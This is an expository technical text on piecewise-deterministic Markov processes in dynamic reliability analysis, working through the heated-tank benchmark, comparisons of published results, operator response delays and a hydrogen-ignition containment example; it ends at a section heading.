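$$S_z(t)=\begin{cases}\exp\left(-\displaystyle\int_0^t\lambda(\phi(s,z))\,ds\right) & t<t^*(z),\\[2mm] 0 & t\ge t^*(z).\end{cases}$$

A vessel at 20 °C with one working pump reaches the boundary in 40 hours if the pump doesn't fail. The pump has a 12% chance of failing before then, at a time with an ordinary probability density. The remaining 88% of the probability falls at exactly hour 40.

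### Constructing a path

The chance of surviving until the accumulated intensity reaches a value $h$ is $e^{-h}$, whatever the shape of $\lambda$. A random jump therefore happens when the accumulated intensity reaches a threshold drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. This gives a way to generate a path:

1. Draw a number between 0 and 1 at random. Minus its logarithm is the threshold.
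2. Follow the flow and add up the intensity until the total reaches the threshold or the process reaches the boundary.
3. Draw the new state from the kernel at that point.
4. Start again from the new state with a new threshold, and continue until the mission ends.

Suppose the vessel starts with both pumps working at 20 °C and the first random number is 0.97. The threshold is then 0.0305, and at an intensity of 0.002 per hour, the accumulated intensity reaches it after 15.2 hours. One pump fails and the liquid starts to warm. If the next random number is 0.40, the new threshold is 0.92. The liquid reaches the 60 °C boundary at hour 55.2, when the accumulated intensity is only 0.13, well below the threshold. Another random number then determines whether the switch works.

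If the second number is 0.95 instead, the threshold is only 0.051. The remaining pump fails after 25.4 hours of warming, at 45.4 °C, and the liquid reaches the switch's setpoint 2.9 hours later.

This procedure covers the whole mission only if the number of jumps is finite. Davis gives an example in which each forced jump lands half as far from the boundary as the one before. The waiting times are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so infinitely many jumps happen before time 2. A model of a controller can have a similar fault, for instance if a pump switches on and off at the same liquid level. Davis assumes that jumps cannot accumulate in this way, and later proofs often need a condition that guarantees this.

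### A Markov chain that contains all the randomness

Each round of the construction uses only the latest post-jump state and fresh random numbers. The post-jump states $Z_n$ and the waiting times $S_n$ between jumps therefore form a discrete-time Markov chain, as *Optimal stopping for partially observed piecewise-deterministic Markov processes* (2012) notes. Nothing random happens between jumps, so the chain determines the whole path. Everdij and Blom (2005), in *Piecewise deterministic Markov processes represented by dynamically coloured Petri nets*, build the process from a sequence of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, two for each jump.

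Gwiżdż and Tyran-Kamińska (2019), in *Densities for piecewise deterministic Markov processes with boundary*, write the probability that the next post-jump state is in a set $B$ as

$$\int_0^{t^*(z)} e^{-H_z(s)}\,\lambda(\phi(s,z))\,Q(\phi(s,z),B)\,ds\;+\;e^{-H_z(t^*(z))}\,Q(\phi(t^*(z),z),B),$$

where $H_z(s)$ is the intensity accumulated along the flow from $z$. The integral covers random jumps at every possible time, and the last term covers the forced jump. From one working pump at 20 °C, the vessel's next jump is to no working pumps with probability 12.0%, to a successful cut-off with probability 86.2%, and to a failed switch with probability 1.8%.

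Between jumps, the current state $\phi(t,z)$ is enough to predict the future, because the chance of surviving a further time $s$, given survival to $t$, is

$$\frac{S_z(t+s)}{S_z(t)}=S_{\phi(t,z)}(s).$$

The intensity accumulated before $t$ cancels out, and the time left until the boundary depends only on the current state. Davis's proof that the process has the Markov property rests mainly on these two facts.

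The chain also makes some calculations easier. *Numerical methods for the exit time of a piecewise-deterministic Markov process* replaces each step of the chain with a finite set of representative values, a technique called quantization. This gives the survival function and the mean exit time without solving a differential equation for the density, and the paper proves that the results converge to the correct values. For a system that runs indefinitely, with repairs, the chain gives the long-run fraction of time spent in any region, which is the average time spent there between jumps divided by the average time between jumps.

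### The probability density of a whole path

Take a path with $n$ jumps. Let $z_k$ be the state after the $k$-th jump, $z_k^-$ the state just before the next one, and $H_k$ the intensity accumulated between them. For the stretch after the last jump, $H_n$ runs to the end of the mission. The density of the path is

$$\prod_{k=0}^{n}e^{-H_k}\;\times\;\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\lambda(z_k^-)^{r_k}\,Q(z_k^-,z_{k+1}),$$

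where $r_k$ is 1 if the jump that ends stretch $k$ is random and 0 if it is forced. Each stretch contributes the probability of lasting as long as it did, and each jump contributes the probability of its outcome. A random jump also contributes the intensity, because it could have come a little earlier or later. A forced jump could not, so it has no such factor.

Suppose the pumps cannot fail once the heat is off. The path in which one pump fails at hour 15.2 and the switch works at hour 55.2 then has the density

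$$0.002\times e^{-0.030}\times e^{-0.128}\times 0.98=0.0017\text{ per hour}.$$

If the second pump also fails, after 25.4 hours of warming, and the switch then works, the path has a density of 0.0000059 per hour squared. This path has two random jump times and the other has one, so their densities have different units. The analyst must integrate each density over a range of jump times before comparing how likely the paths are.

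If two models have the same flow and boundaries, the densities of the same path under each model have the same units. Their ratio is how much more likely the path is under one model than under the other, and methods for simulating rare failures rely on it.

### The generator and its boundary condition

Let $h(z)$ be any quantity that depends on the state, such as the cost of repairing the system if it stopped there. The generator $\mathcal{A}$ turns $h$ into its expected rate of change:

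$$\mathcal{A}h(x,i)=f_i(x)\cdot\nabla h(x,i)+\lambda_i(x)\int\big[h(z')-h(x,i)\big]\,Q\big((x,i),dz'\big).$$

The first term is the change in $h$ as the flow moves the process variables. The second is the rate of random jumps times the average change in $h$ at a jump. Forced jumps do not appear, since they happen at an instant and have no rate. Their effect comes in through a condition at every point $z$ of the active boundary:

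$$h(z)=\int h(z')\,Q(z,dz').$$

The value of $h$ just before a forced jump must equal its average value just after the jump. Forced jumps then don't change $h$ on average, so the rate can omit them. If this condition holds and the changes in $h$ at jumps are limited in size, the expected value of $h$ at time $t$ is its initial value plus the expected integral of $\mathcal{A}h$ up to $t$.

Davis proved exactly which functions the generator applies to. Besides meeting the two conditions just given, $h$ must vary smoothly enough along the flow, but it may be irregular in other directions. Such a complete description is unusual. For processes driven by continuous noise, Davis's lectures give a class of functions that qualify but don't show that there are no others.

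The backward equation of the previous section is $\partial R/\partial t=\mathcal{A}R$ for a process without forced jumps. With the safety switch, the boundary condition supplies the missing part. Let $v(x,i)$ be the probability that the switch fails when the liquid reaches 60 °C. With no pump working, $v$ is 0.10 at every temperature. With one pump working, it is 0.02 at 60 °C, and below that it satisfies $\mathcal{A}v=0$, or

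$$\frac{dv(x,1)}{dx}+\lambda_1(x)\,\big[0.10-v(x,1)\big]=0.$$

The solution is 0.030 at 20 °C. It falls to 0.025 at 50 °C, because a pump that has lasted that long will probably still be working when the switch has to act.

With extra terms for running costs and discounting, the same kind of equation gives the expected cost of operating a system. Mercier and Roussignol use a related backward equation to find how sensitive a result is to each transition-rate parameter. Their method needs one forward solution and one backward solution for all the parameters together, whereas changing the parameters one at a time requires a new computation for each. In the tank example, the sensitivity of the long-run fraction of time at middling levels to one parameter is −0.014469 by their method and −0.014471 by changing the parameter slightly and recomputing.

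### What forced jumps do to the density equation

Within each mode's range, the balance of transport, loss and gain still holds. At the boundary, probability arrives at the rate $f_i\pi$, leaves the mode, and reappears elsewhere according to the kernel. At hour 60, vessels with one working pump reach 60 °C at a rate of 0.0017 per hour. Of this probability, 98% enters the cooling mode and 2%, or 0.000034 per hour, enters the mode with the failed switch. The density at the edge of one mode therefore determines the density at the edge of another. Mathematicians call this a non-local boundary condition, and it makes the equation harder to analyse.

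In 2006, Cocozza-Thivent and colleagues proved that the equations have exactly one solution for processes without forced jumps. A solution exists because the process can be constructed and its distribution satisfies the equations. To prove it is the only one, they had to test candidates against a wider set of functions, which need to be smooth only along the flow.

*Numerical methods for piecewise deterministic Markov processes with boundary* (Goudenège, 2014) extends the uniqueness result to forced jumps. The equation now has two unknowns, the distribution of the state over time and a measure of how often, on average, paths reach each part of the boundary. Goudenège proves that at most one pair satisfies the equation if the intensity is bounded, the flow and kernel are regular enough, and forced jumps do not keep landing arbitrarily close to the boundary. The last condition excludes cases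 like Davis's example of accumulating jumps.

These results cover probability distributions in general, including those that put a positive probability on a single point. Gwiżdż and Tyran-Kamińska prove that the distribution of the state has a density if the initial distribution has one and neither the flow nor the jumps concentrate probability on sets of zero size. Their result doesn't apply to the vessel because it starts at exactly 20 °C, so its initial distribution has no density.

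The density may still integrate to less than 1, because some paths may already have made infinitely many jumps. The paper shows that this cannot happen, and that the density equation is well posed, when the intensity is bounded and the forced jumps meet a condition. Either there are no forced jumps, or each one lands where the flow enters a mode's range, at least some fixed time before the next forced jump. The safety switch meets this condition. If the switch fails, the liquid starts at the lower edge of the new range and needs at least 8 hours to reach 100 °C.

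Cocozza-Thivent, Eymard and Mercier developed a finite volume scheme, which divides the state space into cells and tracks the probability that flows between them. They proved that, without forced jumps, the computed averages converge to the correct ones as the cells and time steps shrink. Goudenège's 2014 paper, *Numerical methods for piecewise deterministic Markov processes with boundary*, shows that a similar scheme for processes with forced jumps has exactly one positive solution, but does not prove convergence. The full paper, which has the same title, proves convergence. *Comparison of numerical methods for the assessment of production availability of a hybrid system* (Eymard and Mercier, 2008) tests a finite volume scheme on a small but realistic case from the gas industry.

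### How the class contains probabilistic dynamics

Devooght and Smidts's model is a PDMP with no active boundary and a jump kernel that changes only the mode. A jump from $(x,i)$ goes to $(x,j)$ with probability $p(i\to j\,|\,x)/\lambda_i(x)$. Integrating the path density over all possible jump times gives the terms of their continuous event tree. Cocozza-Thivent and colleagues derive the same series from the construction of the process.

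Ordinary event trees are also a special case. Their intensity is zero everywhere, so every jump is forced, and each jump has a finite number of outcomes. The theorem of Izquierdo and colleagues covers this case.

Another extension allows the continuous variables to jump. Cocozza-Thivent and colleagues note that the usual model in dynamic reliability does not allow this, but their version does. Jumps matter for repair and ageing. In an example from Mercier and Roussignol, $x$ is a component's age, which increases by one hour per hour and drops to zero when a failed component is replaced. Several such components can also influence each other's failure rates. Davis's definition also allows the number of continuous variables to differ between modes, so a model can leave out the temperature of a standby circuit when the circuit is not running.

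The more general class also lets engineers use a large body of mathematics. Davis developed the lectures mainly for optimal control, and *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* cites work on long-run stability and on when to maintain a corroding structure. The French utility EDF built its PyCATSHOO software tool on PDMPs, according to Chennetier and colleagues.

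Writing down a PDMP for a large plant is difficult because each mode is a combination of the states of all the plant's components. Everdij and Blom address this with a kind of Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each token carries continuous values that change over time, and it moves after a random delay or when its values reach a boundary. Engineers can model each component separately and then connect the models. Everdij and Blom prove that every PDMP can be represented by such a diagram and that every such diagram corresponds to a PDMP.

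### Continuous random noise

PDMPs include almost every continuous-time Markov model without diffusion, which is noise that disturbs the variables at every instant. In a PDMP, the liquid that starts warming at 20 °C reaches 60 °C after exactly 40 hours. Suppose turbulence also made the temperature vary randomly, with a standard deviation that was 0.5 °C after one hour and grew with the square root of time. The time to reach 60 °C would then have a standard deviation of about 3 hours, even if no component failed.

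For such systems, modellers use stochastic hybrid systems, in which the process variables follow differential equations with a noise term. Chennetier and colleagues describe the general version of these models as including PDMPs, and Bect's conservation law covers it. The generator gains a second-derivative term, which represents the spreading caused by the noise. Simulation also takes more computation, because the jump times and post-jump states no longer determine the path between jumps.

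## The heated tank worked in numbers

The heated tank is small enough to work through by hand. Aldemir introduced it in 1987 with the liquid level as the only process variable, and Marseguerra and Zio added the temperature in the mid-1990s. Researchers still use it to compare methods. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which verification tools analysed the tank. *Integrated dynamic probabilistic safety assessments with PyCATSHOO* (Chraibi, Houdebine and colleagues) uses it to show how EDF's software can work with an external physical model.

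### The tank and its parameters

Each of the two pumps raises the liquid level by $G=1.5$ metres per hour when it is on, and the valve lowers it at the same rate when it is open. At the start, pump 1 is on, pump 2 is off, the valve is open and the level is steady at 7 m. If the level falls to 6 m, the controller turns both pumps on and closes the valve. If it rises to 8 m, the controller turns both pumps off and opens the valve. The tank runs dry at 4 m, overflows at 10 m and overheats at 100 °C.

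Let $\nu_1$, $\nu_2$ and $\nu_3$ be 1 when pump 1, pump 2 and the valve let liquid through, and 0 otherwise. The level $h$ and the temperature $\theta$ then follow

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=(\nu_1+\nu_2-\nu_3)\,G,\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=\frac{(\nu_1+\nu_2)\,G\,(15-\theta)+K}{h}.$$

The incoming liquid is at 15 °C, and the heater's strength is $K=23.889$ m·°C per hour. With one pump running, the temperature settles at $15+K/G=30.93$ °C, which is also its starting value. With no pump running, it keeps rising by $K/h$ degrees per hour, or about 4 °C per hour at a level of 6 m.

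Any unit can stick in either position, whatever its position at the time. A stuck unit ignores the controller and never recovers. The failure rate of unit $c$ is $a(\theta)\,l_c$, where $l_c$ is its rate at 20 °C and

$$a(\theta)=\frac{3.0295\,e^{0.05756(\theta-20)}+0.7578\,e^{-0.2301(\theta-20)}}{3.7873}.$$

This factor has its minimum of 1 at 20 °C. It is 1.5 at the starting temperature, 20 at 0 °C and 80 at 100 °C.

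de Saporta and Zhang give $l_1=0.0022831$, $l_2=0.0028571$ and $l_3=0.0015625$ per hour, but leave it unclear what these rates count. Their diagram puts the rate on each arrow, so the valve sticks open at 0.0015625 per hour and sticks closed at the same rate, for a total of 0.003125. Yet they also give the valve a mean life of 640 hours, which is $1/l_3$ and would be right only if $l_3$ were the total. Codetta-Raiteri and Bobbio, in *Evaluation of a benchmark on dynamic reliability via Fluid Stochastic Petri Nets*, use a total of 0.003125 and give half of it to each failure mode. The calculations below also treat $l_c$ as the rate per mode, so the valve's mean life at 20 °C is 320 hours.

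### Two pumps stuck off

Suppose pump 2 sticks in the off position while idle, which changes nothing at first. Later pump 1 sticks off too. The level falls from 7 m to 6 m in 40 minutes, and the controller orders both pumps on and the valve closed. Only the valve responds. The liquid now stands at 6 m with nothing flowing in or out, and the heater is still on.

If the valve sticks closed or keeps working, the tank overheats. If it sticks open, the tank starts to drain. The chance of each follows in four steps, starting at 30.93 °C. (The liquid warms by about 2.5 °C during the 40 minutes, but including this hardly changes the results.)

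1. **Heating time.** The temperature rises by $23.889/6=3.98$ °C per hour. It has 69.07 °C to go, which takes 17.3 hours.
2. **Equivalent age.** Integrating $a(\theta)$ over those hours gives the time at 20 °C that would produce the same accumulated hazard:
$$\int a\,dt=\frac{6}{23.889}\int_{30.93}^{100}a(\theta)\,d\theta=\frac{1363}{3.98}=342\text{ hours}.$$
3. **Chance of sticking.** The accumulated hazard is $0.003125\times 342=1.07$, so the valve sticks with probability $1-e^{-1.07}=0.66$.
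4. **Chance of sticking open.** The two failure modes are equally likely, so this is half of 0.66, or 0.33.

At the fixed 20 °C rate the accumulated hazard would be only $0.003125\times 17.3=0.054$, and the chance of sticking open would be 0.03.

| Temperature | Hours of heating | Factor $a(\theta)$ | Equivalent hours at 20 °C | Valve has stuck open | The same at the fixed 20 °C rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
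| 50 °C | 4.8 | 4.5 | 13 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 70 °C | 9.8 | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| 90 °C | 14.8 | 45 | 190 | 22% | 2.3% |
| 100 °C | 17.3 | 80 | 342 | 33% | 2.6% |

If the valve sticks open near the end, the tank overheats before it runs dry. Draining from 6 m to 4 m takes 1.33 hours, during which the shrinking volume of liquid warms by another 6.5 °C. The tank therefore runs dry first only if the valve sticks open below 93.5 °C. Stopping the integral at that temperature gives 234 equivalent hours and a 26% chance of running dry, compared with 2.4% at the fixed rate. The other 74% of histories end in overheating.

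If $l_3$ were the total rate for both modes, the chance of sticking open would be 21%, and the chance of running dry 15%.

### One valve stuck closed

A single failure can also end in a top event, even if the controller works perfectly. Suppose the valve sticks closed while pump 1 is running. The level rises to 8 m in 40 minutes and the controller turns pump 1 off. The level then stays at 8 m, so the controller does not act again, and the temperature rises by 3 °C per hour. It reaches 100 °C after 23.1 hours.

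Only another failure can stop the heating. If a pump sticks on, cold liquid enters, the temperature falls and the tank overflows 80 minutes later. The 23.1 hours of heating age the pumps as much as 457 hours at 20 °C would. By then pump 1 has stuck on with probability 0.44 and pump 2 with probability 0.46, so the chance that neither has is $0.56\times 0.54=0.30$. The tank therefore overheats in 30% of cases and overflows in 70%. With the failure rates fixed at their 20 °C values, it would overheat in 89% of cases and overflow in 11%.

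In one history that de Saporta and Zhang simulated, the valve sticks closed after 1.71 hours and the controller turns pump 1 off at 2.37 hours. At 18.22 hours, when the liquid is at about 78 °C, pump 2 sticks on.

### All the branches together

In de Saporta and Zhang's version, the controller can fail too. Each time the level reaches 6 m or 8 m, the controller works with probability 0.8, and once it has failed it never works again. This matters most when pump 1 sticks off. The level then falls to 6 m, pump 2 raises it to 8 m, the valve lowers it to 6 m, and the cycle repeats, so the controller has to act every 80 minutes. The tank overflows if the controller first fails at 8 m and runs dry if it first fails at 6 m, which has probability $0.2+0.2\times0.64+0.2\times0.64^2+\dots=0.56$.

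The same reasoning covers every possible first failure. All three units share the factor $a(\theta)$, so the temperature affects when they fail but not which is likely to fail first. The table assumes that no other unit sticks while the level cycles between 6 m and 8 m.

| First failure | Probability | Dry out | Overflow | Overheating | No top event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 stuck on | 17.0% | 0 | 75% | 0 | 25% |
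| Pump 1 stuck off | 17.0% | 56% | 44% | 0 | 0 |
| Pump 2 stuck on | 21.3% | 0 | 80% | 0 | 20% |
| Pump 2 stuck off | 21.3% | 22% | 26% | 27% | 25% |
| Valve stuck open | 11.7% | 27% | 28% | 0 | 45% |
| Valve stuck closed | 11.7% | 0 | 76% | 24% | 0 |
| **All, weighted by probability** | | **17.4%** | **55.0%** | **8.5%** | **19.1%** |

In 100,000 simulated histories of 1,000 hours each, de Saporta and Zhang report dry out in 16.65%, overflow in 54.55% and overheating in 9.13%. The hand calculation is within a percentage point of each figure. Its error probably comes from the assumption about cycling, because a tank with pump 1 stuck off cycles for about six hours on average before the controller fails, and another unit may well stick during that time.

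The comparison also suggests that each rate applies to a single failure mode. If the rates were totals for both modes, the hand calculation would give 10.6% overheating and 53.4% overflow, both further from the simulation results.

With the failure rates fixed at their 20 °C values and everything else unchanged, the probabilities are 16.2% for dry out, 48.2% for overflow and 16.5% for overheating. The effect of temperature on the components therefore halves the risk of overheating, even though every component fails more often in hot liquid. When the flow has stopped, heat also makes the pumps more likely to stick on and the valve more likely to stick open, and these failures end the heating. The total probability of a top event is 81% with or without the temperature effect, so the effect matters only to an analyst who needs the separate probabilities, for example to choose between a larger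 overflow basin and a heater cut-out.

### Published results

Papers on "the heated tank" often describe different systems. Codetta Raiteri (2011), in *SAN models of a benchmark on dynamic reliability*, separates the versions that Marseguerra and Zio simulated in 1996. Some have no heater, and their pumps and valve move the level by only 0.6 m per hour. The heated ones start at 15.67 °C and have a much weaker heater than de Saporta and Zhang's, with $K=1$ instead of 23.889. For a tank with the 180 m² cross-section that Codetta-Raiteri and Bobbio assume, these values of $K$ correspond to about 0.2 and 5 megawatts. At a level of 6 m, the weaker heater takes 506 hours to bring the liquid to 100 °C, and the stronger one takes 17.

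The table gives the probability of each top event within 1,000 hours. A fluid Petri net extends the Petri nets of the previous section with places that hold a continuous amount, such as the liquid level. A stochastic activity network is another variant of a Petri net.

| Version | Source | Method | Dry out | Overflow | Overheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heater, controller never fails | Codetta Raiteri | Activity network, simulated | 11.7% | 48.6% | – |
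| No heater, failure rates depend on each unit's position | Codetta Raiteri | Activity network, simulated | 8.0% | 36.5% | – |
| No heater, controller fails once in 10 demands | Codetta Raiteri | Activity network, simulated | 16.2% | 52.8% | – |
| Weak heater, controller never fails | Codetta Raiteri | Activity network, simulated | 12.4% | 49.9% | 12.7% |
| Weak heater, controller fails once in 5 demands | Codetta-Raiteri and Bobbio | Fluid Petri net, simulated | 19.2% | 55.3% | 6.8% |
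| Weak heater, controller fails once in 5 demands | Codetta Raiteri | Activity network, simulated | 17.7% | 55.4% | 7.3% |
| Strong heater, controller fails once in 5 demands | de Saporta and Zhang | PDMP, simulated | 16.7% | 54.6% | 9.1% |

In *Modelling Dynamic Reliability via Fluid Petri Nets*, Codetta-Raiteri and Bobbio analyzed two of these versions by other methods. For the second row, they divided the level into 1 m steps and solved the resulting model without simulation, which gave 8.0% for dry out and 36.7% for overflow. A simulated fluid Petri net with a continuous level gave ranges that contain both figures. For the weak heater with a perfect controller, their fluid Petri net gave 12.6%, 49.7% and 13.2%.

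Codetta Raiteri describes most of the activity-network results as similar to Marseguerra and Zio's Monte Carlo results. The exception is a version with repairs, where the two agree only in order of magnitude.

An unreliable controller makes overheating less likely in the weak-heater versions, because the tank often runs dry or overflows before the liquid heats up. Codetta Raiteri also simulated a controller whose chance of failure grows by half with each demand. The results barely changed, at 17.9%, 55.7% and 7.0%.

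### What the agreement shows

When several methods give the same numbers for one version, they probably all implement the level equation and the control rules correctly. The weak-heater results are a much weaker test of the temperature loop, because simple counting almost reproduces them. If the controller never fails and all three units eventually stick, there are eight equally likely combinations of stuck positions. One empties the tank (12.5%), four make it overflow (50%), one stops all flow so that the tank overheats (12.5%), and two keep it in balance. This count uses neither the temperature equation nor any failure rate.

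Results at earlier times are a better test, and there the methods differ. At 200 hours, with a perfect controller, the fluid Petri net gives a 6.8% chance of dry out and the activity network 7.9%. The second figure is close to what constant failure rates would give. With a perfect controller the tank runs dry only if all three units have stuck in one particular combination, so if the rates kept their initial values at 15.67 °C, the probability by time $t$ would be

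$$\frac18\prod_{c=1}^{3}\left(1-e^{-2.36\,\lambda_c t}\right),$$

where $\lambda_c$ is the total failure rate of unit $c$ at 20 °C and 2.36 is the temperature factor at the start, as these papers print it. The formula gives 8.0%, 11.6% and 12.3% at 200, 400 and 600 hours. Codetta Raiteri reports 7.9%, 11.7% and 12.4%. A simulation that never updated its failure rates would have produced practically the same dry-out figures.

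The temperature factor differs between the papers. The two Petri-net papers and Codetta Raiteri's report print it as $0.2\,e^{0.005756(T-20)}+0.8\,e^{-0.2301(T-20)}$. Compared with de Saporta and Zhang's version, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 are swapped and the first exponent is ten times smaller. The printed factor falls to 0.3 at 100 °C instead of rising to 80, so the components would fail less often in hot liquid. This may be only a printing error, but we can't tell from the 1,000-hour results for the weak heater whether it was also in the code.

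The fluid Petri net with the unreliable controller also gives an odd result, a 0.02% chance that the tank overheats by hour 100. The weak heater would need at least 337 hours to overheat it, even if the level stayed at 4 m throughout. The model may keep running after the tank has run dry, when the little liquid left would heat faster.

The strong-heater version is a stricter test because temperature changes the balance between its top events so much. In *Dynamic Reliability by Using Simulink and Stateflow*, Zhang, de Saporta and colleagues (2013) built a general-purpose simulator that solves the tank's equations numerically in steps of 0.01 hours. They compared it with the 2008 program of Zhang and colleagues, which uses exact solutions of the equations and had generated ten million histories. The new results approached the old ones as the number of histories grew from 1,000 to 100,000. Because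 the two programs share all of their assumptions and some of their authors, the match supports the numerical solution but not the choice of failure rates. The new simulator took about 23 hours on a laptop to generate 100,000 histories, compared with 16 minutes for the 2008 program.

None of these comparisons involves a real tank. The benchmark's designers chose exponential functions to make failure rates depend very strongly on temperature, so the size of the effect in the benchmark doesn't indicate how large it would be in a working plant.

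### Repairs and maintenance

Top events are so common in the standard benchmark partly because failed units are never repaired. In Codetta Raiteri's version with repairs, freeing a stuck unit takes five hours on average once the level has first left the normal range. This version has no heater and moves the top events to 5 m above and below the starting level. Within 500 hours, the tank runs dry with probability 0.05% and overflows with probability 1.4%.

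De Saporta and Zhang wanted to choose one time to stop the tank and replace every stuck unit. The reward for stopping grows almost in proportion to the hours of operation. It shrinks if the level is outside 6–8 m or the temperature is above 50 °C, and falls to zero at a top event. Their method recalculates the stopping time from the new state after each jump. With this rule, the chance of a top event falls from 80.33% to 0.02%, and the average reward rises from 211.80 to 330.87.

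The best stopping time varies widely between histories, so a fixed maintenance date would do much worse than the rule. In 14% of histories, the tank runs for the full 1,000 hours under the rule. In the history with the stuck valve described above, the rule stops the tank after 18.8 hours, about 45 minutes before it would have overflowed.

The average reward improves partly because the baseline is harsh: an unmaintained tank is always left to run towards 1,000 hours and earns nothing if it fails, even at hour 900. The method also assumes that the operator knows the exact state at every jump and can intervene at the chosen moment. The level can reach a top event within 80 minutes of a failed controller demand, so a slow repair crew would prevent far fewer of these failures.

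## Delays, memory and digital components

The heated tank's controller acts the moment the liquid reaches a setpoint, but many real responses take time. An operator has to notice an alarm and decide what to do. A valve may open some seconds after its signal. Hydrogen burns only if it is still flammable when something ignites it. The Chapman-Kolmogorov equation omits such delays and has the system change course as soon as it crosses a setpoint. Labeau and Izquierdo (2005) conclude that the theory of Devooght and Smidts does not apply as it stands when a delay is random and too long to neglect.

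### The time since entering a mode

Suppose the tank's controller has failed, and an alarm sounds when the level has reached 8 m and is rising by 1.5 m per hour. An operator has 80 minutes to stop the pump before the tank overflows at 10 m, and takes 30 minutes on average. With a constant response rate of 1/30 per minute, very quick and very slow responses would be common. The table compares the constant rate with a more realistic gamma distribution, which has the same mean and a shape parameter of 4, and makes such responses rare.

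| Minutes since the alarm | Level | Response rate per minute, gamma | No response yet, gamma | No response yet, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 m | 0.003 | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 8.25 m | 0.015 | 95.4% | 71.7% |
| 30 | 8.75 m | 0.060 | 43.3% | 36.8% |
| 60 | 9.5 m | 0.090 | 4.2% | 13.5% |
| 80 | 10 m | 0.100 | 0.6% | 6.9% |

The constant rate makes an overflow eleven times as likely. A rate that depends on the level would not solve the problem in general, because the tank fills twice as fast with both pumps on, so the level does not determine how long the alarm has been sounding.

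A semi-Markov process handles this by letting the transition rates depend on the time $s$ since the system entered its current mode. Leaving out the process variables for the moment, the probability density of moving from mode $i$ to mode $j$ after a time $s$ is

$$q_{ij}(s)=p(i\to j\,|\,s)\,\exp\left(-\int_0^s\lambda_i(v)\,dv\right).$$

An analyst can also specify $q_{ij}$ directly, for instance from recorded response times. But the chance of having left the mode by any given time, summed over all destinations, plus the chance of still being in it must equal 1 (Izquierdo Rocha, Hortal Reymundo and colleagues, 2017, *The Importance of Accident Time Evolution in Regulatory Safety Assessment*).

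The ingoing density, the rate at which systems enter a mode, then satisfies

$$\varphi_j(t)=\pi_j(0)\,\delta(t)+\sum_{i\neq j}\int_0^t\varphi_i(\tau)\,q_{ij}(t-\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where the first term counts the initial mode as an entry at time zero. With process variables, $q_{ij}$ also depends on their values at entry, since these determine the trajectory that follows. Devooght and Smidts used semi-Markov modes in their 1996 paper so that the theory could include human error.

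A semi-Markov process has only one clock, however, and every transition resets it. Suppose that 25 minutes after the alarm, pump 2 sticks in the off position while idle. This changes the system's mode but doesn't affect the operator, who has a 45% chance of acting within the next ten minutes. The semi-Markov model would restart the clock at zero and give a chance of 4.6%.

### Stimulus, delay and event

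Labeau and Izquierdo divide a transition into two phases. First, the conditions that trigger the event are met, which they call the activation of a stimulus. Then a delay passes before the event occurs. Each event has its own stimulus, so several delays can run at once.

Let $f(a)$ be the probability density of activation at time $a$, and $h(d)$ the density of a delay of length $d$. If nothing else happens in the meantime, the event occurs at time $t$ with density

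$$q(t)=\int_0^t f(a)\,h(t-a)\,da.$$

When several stimuli compete, this density has to be multiplied by the probability that no other event comes first.

The model also needs rules for what each event does to the stimuli already active. When the operator stops the pump, the operator's stimulus ends. If pump 2 sticks before then, that stimulus stays active and its delay continues. If the level falls below 8 m by itself, the alarm stops and the stimulus is no longer active. If the level rises again, the modeller has to decide whether the delay restarts or continues from where it stopped. The choice makes no difference if the delay has a constant rate, but it does for the gamma distribution in the table.

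If every delay is zero, the event occurs at the moment of activation, so $h$ is a Dirac delta at zero and $q(t)=f(t)$. For a pump that fails at random, $f$ is the hazard rate times the survival function, as in the equations of Devooght and Smidts. For a controller that acts at a setpoint, $f$ is concentrated at the moment the process reaches the setpoint, which makes the event a forced jump of a PDMP. The stimulus-driven theory therefore includes both earlier theories as special cases.

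A delay can be neglected if the process moves little while it lasts. In the tank, the level has a margin of 2 m. It rises 4 mm during the 10 seconds a valve takes to open, and 75 cm if an operator takes half an hour to respond.

### Hydrogen in a containment building

Delays can also change the order of events. When hydrogen burns inside a reactor's containment building, for example, the pressure rises within seconds, and a relief valve and the building's wall, each with an uncertain limit, respond to it. The numbers below are illustrative.

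After an accident, hydrogen collects in the building. The mixture becomes flammable, which activates the stimulus for ignition, and stays flammable for 40 minutes, until steam makes it inert. During that time it ignites at a rate of 0.02 per minute, so the chance of a fire is 55%. Burning raises the pressure from 2 bar, at 0.5 bar per second, to a peak that depends on how much hydrogen has collected. The peak is 4 bar if ignition is immediate and rises by 1 bar for every ten minutes of delay, up to 8 bar.

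The relief valve opens at a pressure $V$ between 4 and 6 bar, and the wall ruptures at a pressure $W$ between 5 and 9 bar, with every value in each range equally likely. Once the valve is open, the pressure stops rising. On average the valve opens at 5 bar and the wall holds until 7 bar, so an analyst who used the averages would conclude that the wall never ruptures. But the ranges overlap. In a fire that would peak at 7 bar or more, the wall ruptures before the valve opens with probability

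$$P(W<V)=\int_5^6\frac12\cdot\frac{v-5}{4}\,dv=\frac1{16}.$$

Suppose the valve takes 2 seconds to open after the pressure reaches $V$. The pressure rises by 1 bar in that time, so the wall ruptures before the valve opens if $W<V+1$, which has probability 1/4. Smaller fires are less dangerous, and a fire whose pressure peaks below 5 bar cannot rupture the wall. Averaging over the possible ignition times gives the following results.

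| Model | Probability of rupture |
|---|---|
| Average limits, with or without the valve's delay | 0 |
| Uncertain limits, valve opens at once | 2.0% |
| Uncertain limits, valve opens after 2 seconds | 6.8% |
| The same, but the hydrogen stays flammable indefinitely | 18% |

In the last row, the ignition stimulus never deactivates, so every history ends in a fire, including the 45% in which the steam would have prevented one.

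Faster ignition makes the building safer in this model. At an ignition rate of 0.1 per minute, a fire is almost certain (98%), but the chance of rupture falls from 6.8% to 4.8% because most of the hydrogen burns before much has collected.

The time of ignition can vary from one accident to another, but a particular wall has one strength, which the analyst does not know. The 6.8% is therefore an average over possible wall strengths. A wall that ruptures at 5.5 bar would fail in 22% of such accidents, and one that holds until 7 bar would never fail.

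### Checking that a safety system was needed

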